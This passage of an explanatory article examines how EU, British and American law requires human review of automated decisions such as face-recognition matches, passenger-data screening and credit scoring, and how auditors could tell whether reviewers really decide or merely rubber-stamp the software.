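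This goes well beyond putting a person at the end of the process. A system that was usually wrong could have failed the error assessment before any officer had to correct it. The SMART researchers also had a practical reason not to rely on people alone. They had found that staff who ignored security rules or misused their access were among the biggest weaknesses of surveillance systems. A later project, RESPECT, extended the model law to all surveillance by public bodies.

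### The rules since 2016

The EU replaced both older rules in 2016. Its *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, better known as the GDPR, covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The processing no longer has to evaluate personal aspects, so the rule can cover a simple match. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

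The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), applies to police forces and also covers purely domestic data. Article 11 requires governments to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions with safeguards that include "at least the right to obtain human intervention".

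The right to obtain human intervention can come too late. Someone who uses it after a wrongful arrest has already been handcuffed. Similarly, the EDPS says that systems that pick out people for arrest and search can do harm before a person assesses the case and releases the suspect.

Adding a person before the decision is made is easy, and it may take the decision outside both rules. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines on the GDPR, finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who signs whatever the computer prints therefore doesn't count. It is less clear whether an officer counts if they have full authority to reject a match but nearly always agree with the software.

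Wilson and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside the GDPR's rule because a person is nominally involved. *When is a decision automated?* (2024), an article about migration and asylum, similarly argues that the legal definitions don't fit well with practice, where software mostly assists officials instead of replacing them.

### Passenger data and the review before action

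The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about airline bookings. Airlines give governments passenger name records, which include itineraries, contact details and payment information. Computers compare these with databases of wanted people and with profiles of suspicious travel. Vermeulen and Bellanova pointed out when the EU scheme was still a proposal that such a system has to collect everybody's bookings before it can process them to target particular people.

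In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the court considered a planned agreement to send such data to Canada. It reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data always has some margin of error. A person therefore had to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure that harmed the passenger. The court also objected to other parts of the agreement, and the EU could not conclude it as drafted.

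The court developed this in 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the EU's own passenger-data scheme. It upheld the scheme but interpreted it narrowly. Staff must review every match, following clear rules that make their decisions consistent, and keep records so that others can check the review was lawful. If the reviewer's result differs from the computer's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. The court also ruled out self-learning software that could change the criteria for suspicion without human involvement.

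The judgment contains a rare figure on what reviewers do. In 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated checks were false matches, so they were plainly not approving everything. Because the figure comes from their own decisions, it doesn't show how many real targets they dismissed or how many of the matches they accepted were right.

The reviewers' working conditions probably helped. Airlines first send passenger data one to two days before departure, and a reviewer can often reject a match on a common name by comparing dates of birth. An officer watching a crowd has seconds to decide, and can usually compare only the two faces that the software has already found similar.

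### When a score is already a decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the court considered the automated part of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no protection from the scoring, which in practice determined the outcome.

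The ruling was about credit scores under the GDPR, so applying it to a face-recognition alert is an inference. Like a credit score, the alert comes from software that compares a number with a threshold. If officers stop nearly everyone it flags, they draw strongly on it, and the alert could itself count as the decision. The rule would then still apply even if an officer glanced at the alert on a phone before making the stop. For police, that rule would be Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which would require a law authorising the automated decision and providing safeguards.

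There are two good objections. First, an officer can compare the faces, whereas a lender can't recalculate a credit score by looking at the applicant. Second, a short conversation in the street may not affect someone as significantly as being refused a loan, although an arrest surely does.

The answer might therefore differ between uses of the same software. In the London trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers dismissed 16 of 42 alerts, so it is hard to say they agreed almost automatically. A detective who arrests somebody based only on a match, as Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges happened in Kentucky, would be acting much more like the lender.

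### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, with duties that apply even though a person makes the final decision. Its Article 14 requires designers to make "high-risk" systems possible to oversee. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people assigned to this must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
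- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

These are duties to *enable* good oversight. A supplier could explain automation bias in a manual and provide a large "reject" button, and operators might still approve almost everything. In the face-matching experiments, even people told to ignore the software's labels followed them to some extent.

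A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of the harder false ones. To show what a second checker might add, the table applies these rates to the earlier example of a million passers-by, assuming that the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated.

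| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| One checker | 30 | 21 | 59% |
| Two checkers, who must both agree | 20 | 4 | 82% |

The second checker prevents most of the remaining wrongful stops, but the two checkers together let more than half of the correctly flagged people go. In practice both effects would be weaker, because people tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces. The benefit would shrink further if the second checker knew the first one's answer.

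The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the rule easier to satisfy. One of the two people may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. An operator in a van and an officer on the pavement could therefore be the two checkers.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. A government could use this exception to let a single officer confirm a match, for instance because a suspect would be gone before a second officer could check. A football club searching for banned fans would then have to follow the rule, while the police outside the stadium, who can arrest people, would not. The other duties in Article 14 would still apply to the police system.

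### When the duties apply

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and the new dates cover AI for law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

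Older systems have more time to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended rules, including those for the EU's large shared databases, such as the Entry/Exit System.

| System | Duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
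| AI in the EU's large databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A police force that installs face recognition in early 2027 could thus use it for more than three years before having to meet Article 14. In the meantime, the force would still have to follow the Law Enforcement Directive. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or a suspect in a serious crime.

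### Britain

The leading British judgment suggests that a human check may do little to make a system lawful if it has other legal faults. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned faces on a shopping street and at a protest he attended. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because the force's data protection assessment was inadequate.

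The force had also never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that a person reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating. It noted that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying others. The court did not find that the software was biased.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions, with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles generally allow automated decisions with safeguards, but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The Act made parallel changes for the police.

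It also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than "solely" alone, because a token signature is plainly not meaningful involvement. But someone still has to judge what counts as meaningful, and ministers can make regulations about it.

Britain had no statute written specifically for police face recognition when the Home Office opened a consultation on one in December 2025. Forces have relied instead on general police powers, data protection law and official guidance. The consultation's proposals included rules on when the police may use such technology and a single body to oversee it. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police defeated a legal challenge to its use of live face recognition in a judicial review.

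### States and cities in America

The United States has mostly left the matter to states and cities. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, so it did not have to define a proper human check. Washington State instead regulated the technology with a 2020 law that requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, by trained people with authority to change them. Agencies must also test the system in working conditions before using it for such decisions.

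Washington's law also forbids police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Maryland adopted a similar limit in 2024. Detroit accepted a stricter limit that year when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Detectives there may not arrest someone, or show a witness the person's photograph in a line-up, on the basis of a match alone.

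The line-up rule deals with a problem that an extra checker can make worse. The software finds somebody who looks like the culprit, so a witness may well pick the same person. The file then appears to contain two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance. A phone record that places the suspect in another town does not depend on that resemblance.

Requiring independent evidence is a better safeguard against wrongful arrest than requiring another person to look at the same two pictures. It also gives a court something definite to check. It is less useful in the street, where officers usually have no other evidence until they have stopped the person.

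### What meaningful oversight requires

The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who list four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Authority and intentions depend on the employer as much as on the operator.

In Poland's former system for sorting jobseekers, advisers were formally allowed to change the computer's classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, internal targets rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they issued. A police force that judged its camera teams by arrests alone could similarly encourage them to accept doubtful matches.

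Good intentions may not be enough to counter an unfair system either. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some got recommendations from software designed to reduce bias, and others from software that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

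The EDPS recommends giving operators enough time, training them on real examples of the system's failures and, where the work allows, having them judge a case before they see the machine's answer. It also discusses having a second person check important decisions, either by reviewing the first person's decision or by judging the case independently. Independent judgment fits the AI Act's word "separately" better and avoids the risk that the second person just agrees with a colleague.

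When a system makes too many decisions to review individually, staff can check a sample. This finds errors only after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample don't benefit unless the organisation fixes the cause of the errors. The EDPS therefore suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups.

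None of this can make a system acceptable if it has no scientific basis or violates people's rights. The EDPS wants public review and approval before deployment, and a ban on unlawful systems. Green's proposal and the approval stage in SMART's model law are similar.

### Better decisions or somewhere to put the blame?

Defenders of oversight duties can point to the passenger-data reviewers, who rejected most of the computer's matches before anyone acted on them. Critics, including Green, answer that such duties let organisations buy poor systems and blame the operator for the results. These claims can both be true of the same system, since a reviewer who removes five out of six wrong matches may still be blamed for the one that remains.

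Organisations usually know how often people agree with the machine, but that statistic can't settle whether people are really making the decisions. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Suppose a similar system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and officers overrule it in five. The agreement rate would be 95% whether officers had corrected five of the system's errors or rejected five correct recommendations.

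| The five cases officers overrule | Right before review | Right after review |
|---|---|---|
| All machine errors | 90 | 95 |
| All correct recommendations | 90 | 85 |

Officers agree with 95% of the recommendations in both rows, but they halve the number of errors in one and increase it by half in the other. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs evidence of which recommendations were right, and that evidence must come from a source other than the machine or the officers.

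The logs required by the AI Act will only partly help to show whether a person made a real decision. For remote biometric identification, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires logs to record when the system was used, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. They don't have to record how long the verifiers looked, whether they disagreed or what other evidence they had, so a log could meet these requirements even if two competent people had each pressed "confirm" after one second.

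*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and that staff attended a course, but finding out whether staff catch wrong matches requires testing them on matches already known to be right or wrong.

A useful record of each alert would contain the operator's judgement before and after seeing the machine's output, the time taken, any other evidence and whether the alert turned out to be correct. It would include rejected alerts, so that the real targets people dismissed could be counted. Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people who work with AI about how often they overrule it, and to observe them at work, which could reveal pressures that a log would not record.

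To test for blame-shifting, investigators need records of what happened after mistakes. The EDPS says that when an operator misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than the operator could manage. If the records show that an organisation disciplined operators for years without changing the threshold, the staffing or the software, the critics are probably right about it. The records should also show how many alerts each operator had to handle on the day of the mistake, and whether anyone had warned managers that it was too many.
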